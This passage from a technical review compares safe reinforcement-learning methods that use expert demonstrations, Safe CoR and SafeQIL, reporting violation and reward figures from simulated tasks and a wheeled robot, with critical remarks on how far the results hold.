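The method adds 0.1 times this score to the reward and 0.01 times it to the safety cost. Resembling the fast expert therefore raises the reward but also uses up part of the agent's allowance for unsafe behaviour. The score is a crude form of imitation, because the mean squared distance to a set of states depends only on the set's average and spread. It also contains no information about either expert's actions.

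Kwon and colleagues added the score to five existing algorithms that limit a safety cost. On a simulated navigation task, the addition reduced violations during training by 7% to 29%, while the final reward rose for three algorithms and fell for two. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the best combination cut violations per episode from 23.3 to 8.9 with almost no change in its 94% success rate. The careful expert had 9.1 violations per episode but succeeded only 62% of the time. Adding the score to another algorithm lowered its success rate from 17% to 2%.

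They also tested three of the algorithms on a real wheeled robot, the Jackal, after training in simulation.

| Algorithm | Reward, without and with the score | Violations, without and with the score |
|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 9.4, 13.0 | 349, 41 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 8.9, 16.3 | 19, 0 |
| OffTRC | 21.6, 22.0 | 0, 0 |

The paper's main result, 39% better performance and 88% fewer violations, applies only to SDAC. Even with the score, SDAC's safety cost was 58, more than twice the limit of 25. OffTRC, which used no demonstrations, had no violations and earned more reward than the other two did with demonstrations.

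Part of the gain in safety may come from a stricter limit. The Jackal was allowed an average cost of 0.025 per step, and a score of 0.5 uses up 0.005 of that, or a fifth, before the robot does anything unsafe. Kwon and colleagues did not test the original algorithms with the limit lowered by that amount. They did run SDAC on the simulated navigation task with a more cautious setting and no demonstrations. This version had about 7,800 violations during training, compared with 24,600 for SDAC with the score, but its reward was 13.8 instead of 19.3.

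On the same task, they also added a copying term to SDAC. Copying the fast expert pushed the cost above the limit, and copying the careful one improved neither reward nor safety. They did not test a copying term that used both experts.

### Learning safety from familiar states

Safe CoR still needs a safety cost. SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, introduced, is for cases in which the agent receives a task reward but no information about what counts as a violation. A classifier learns to estimate the probability φ that a state came from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the critic learns mainly from the task reward *r*. In unfamiliar ones it learns mainly from a penalty, log φ. In effect, the reward for a step is

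φ*r* + (1 − φ) log φ

With a task reward of 1, a state with a φ of 0.9 is worth 0.89 and a state with a φ of 0.1 is worth −1.97. The method also discourages the critic from giving an unfamiliar state a higher value than a matching demonstrated one. An agent that has strayed can still earn a high value by returning to familiar states, so it has a reason to recover even if no demonstration shows how. But the method also penalizes unfamiliar states that may be safe.

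Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 violation-free human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with three other methods: ordinary SAC; VICRL, which is designed to infer the constraint; and SAC-GAIL, which replaces the task reward with a score for resembling the demonstrations. Each entry gives the reward, then the safety cost, averaged over three runs.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC | Human |
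|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 7.2, 45 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 11.9, 34 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 0.1, 98 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push a box | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 0.8, 88 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 93% lower than SAC's on every task, but never came close to the human's cost of zero. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although it earned far less reward on two of those. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the button and box tasks, so it avoided violations there largely without doing the task.

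The limit on the values of unfamiliar states may not be responsible for the lower cost. Without the limit, the average cost on the goal task fell from 34 to 29, though it varied much more between runs. Three runs are too few to establish either difference.

Of these methods, only SAC-GAIL learned without a task reward. Its average cost was higher than SafeQIL's on all four tasks, but it earned more reward on three of them. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) adds a safety cost to this kind of imitation. The cost discourages actions that push the system towards unsafe regions, much like the penalty Yang and colleagues used for their navigation robot. They had to specify the safety condition by hand, but the newer method learns it from observations without safety labels.
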